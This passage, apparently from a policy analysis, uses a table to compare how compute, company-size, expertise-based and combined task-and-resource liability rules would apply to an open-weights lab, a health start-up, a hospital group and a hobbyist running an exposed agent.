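In the table, the company-size trigger is revenue above $500 million, and the expertise standard is the negligence rule that holds people to the skill their work requires. The last column is a combined rule, with minimum duties based on the task and extra duties based on resources. Under this rule, publishing a model counts as a task, so the laboratory has duties too, and toolmakers must provide safe defaults.

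| Actor | Compute or capability trigger | Company-size trigger | Deployer-expertise standard | Minimum duties by task, extra duties by resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that publishes the weights | Compute misses it; a capability test catches it only if somebody has to run one | Misses it, unless a rich patron's revenue counts | Does not cover it as a deployer; a court may still expect expert care over the release | Tests the model with its refusals removed before release, with government help if it lacks money |
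| Two-person health start-up | No duty for using the model | Exempt | Must show the skill that health advice requires, but a victim has to sue and the founders may be unable to pay | Clinician checks answers before launch; chatbot sends users to a doctor; no outside audit |
| Hospital group | No duty for using the model | Covered if the rule applies to deployers, which California's does not | Must use its clinicians' and AI team's skill | Same minimum as the start-up, plus outside tests and daily monitoring |
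| Hobbyist with an exposed agent | No duty | Exempt | Must take ordinary care, but the victim may never identify him | Password and limits on the agent's actions; the tool's defaults supply most of this even if he has never heard of the rule |
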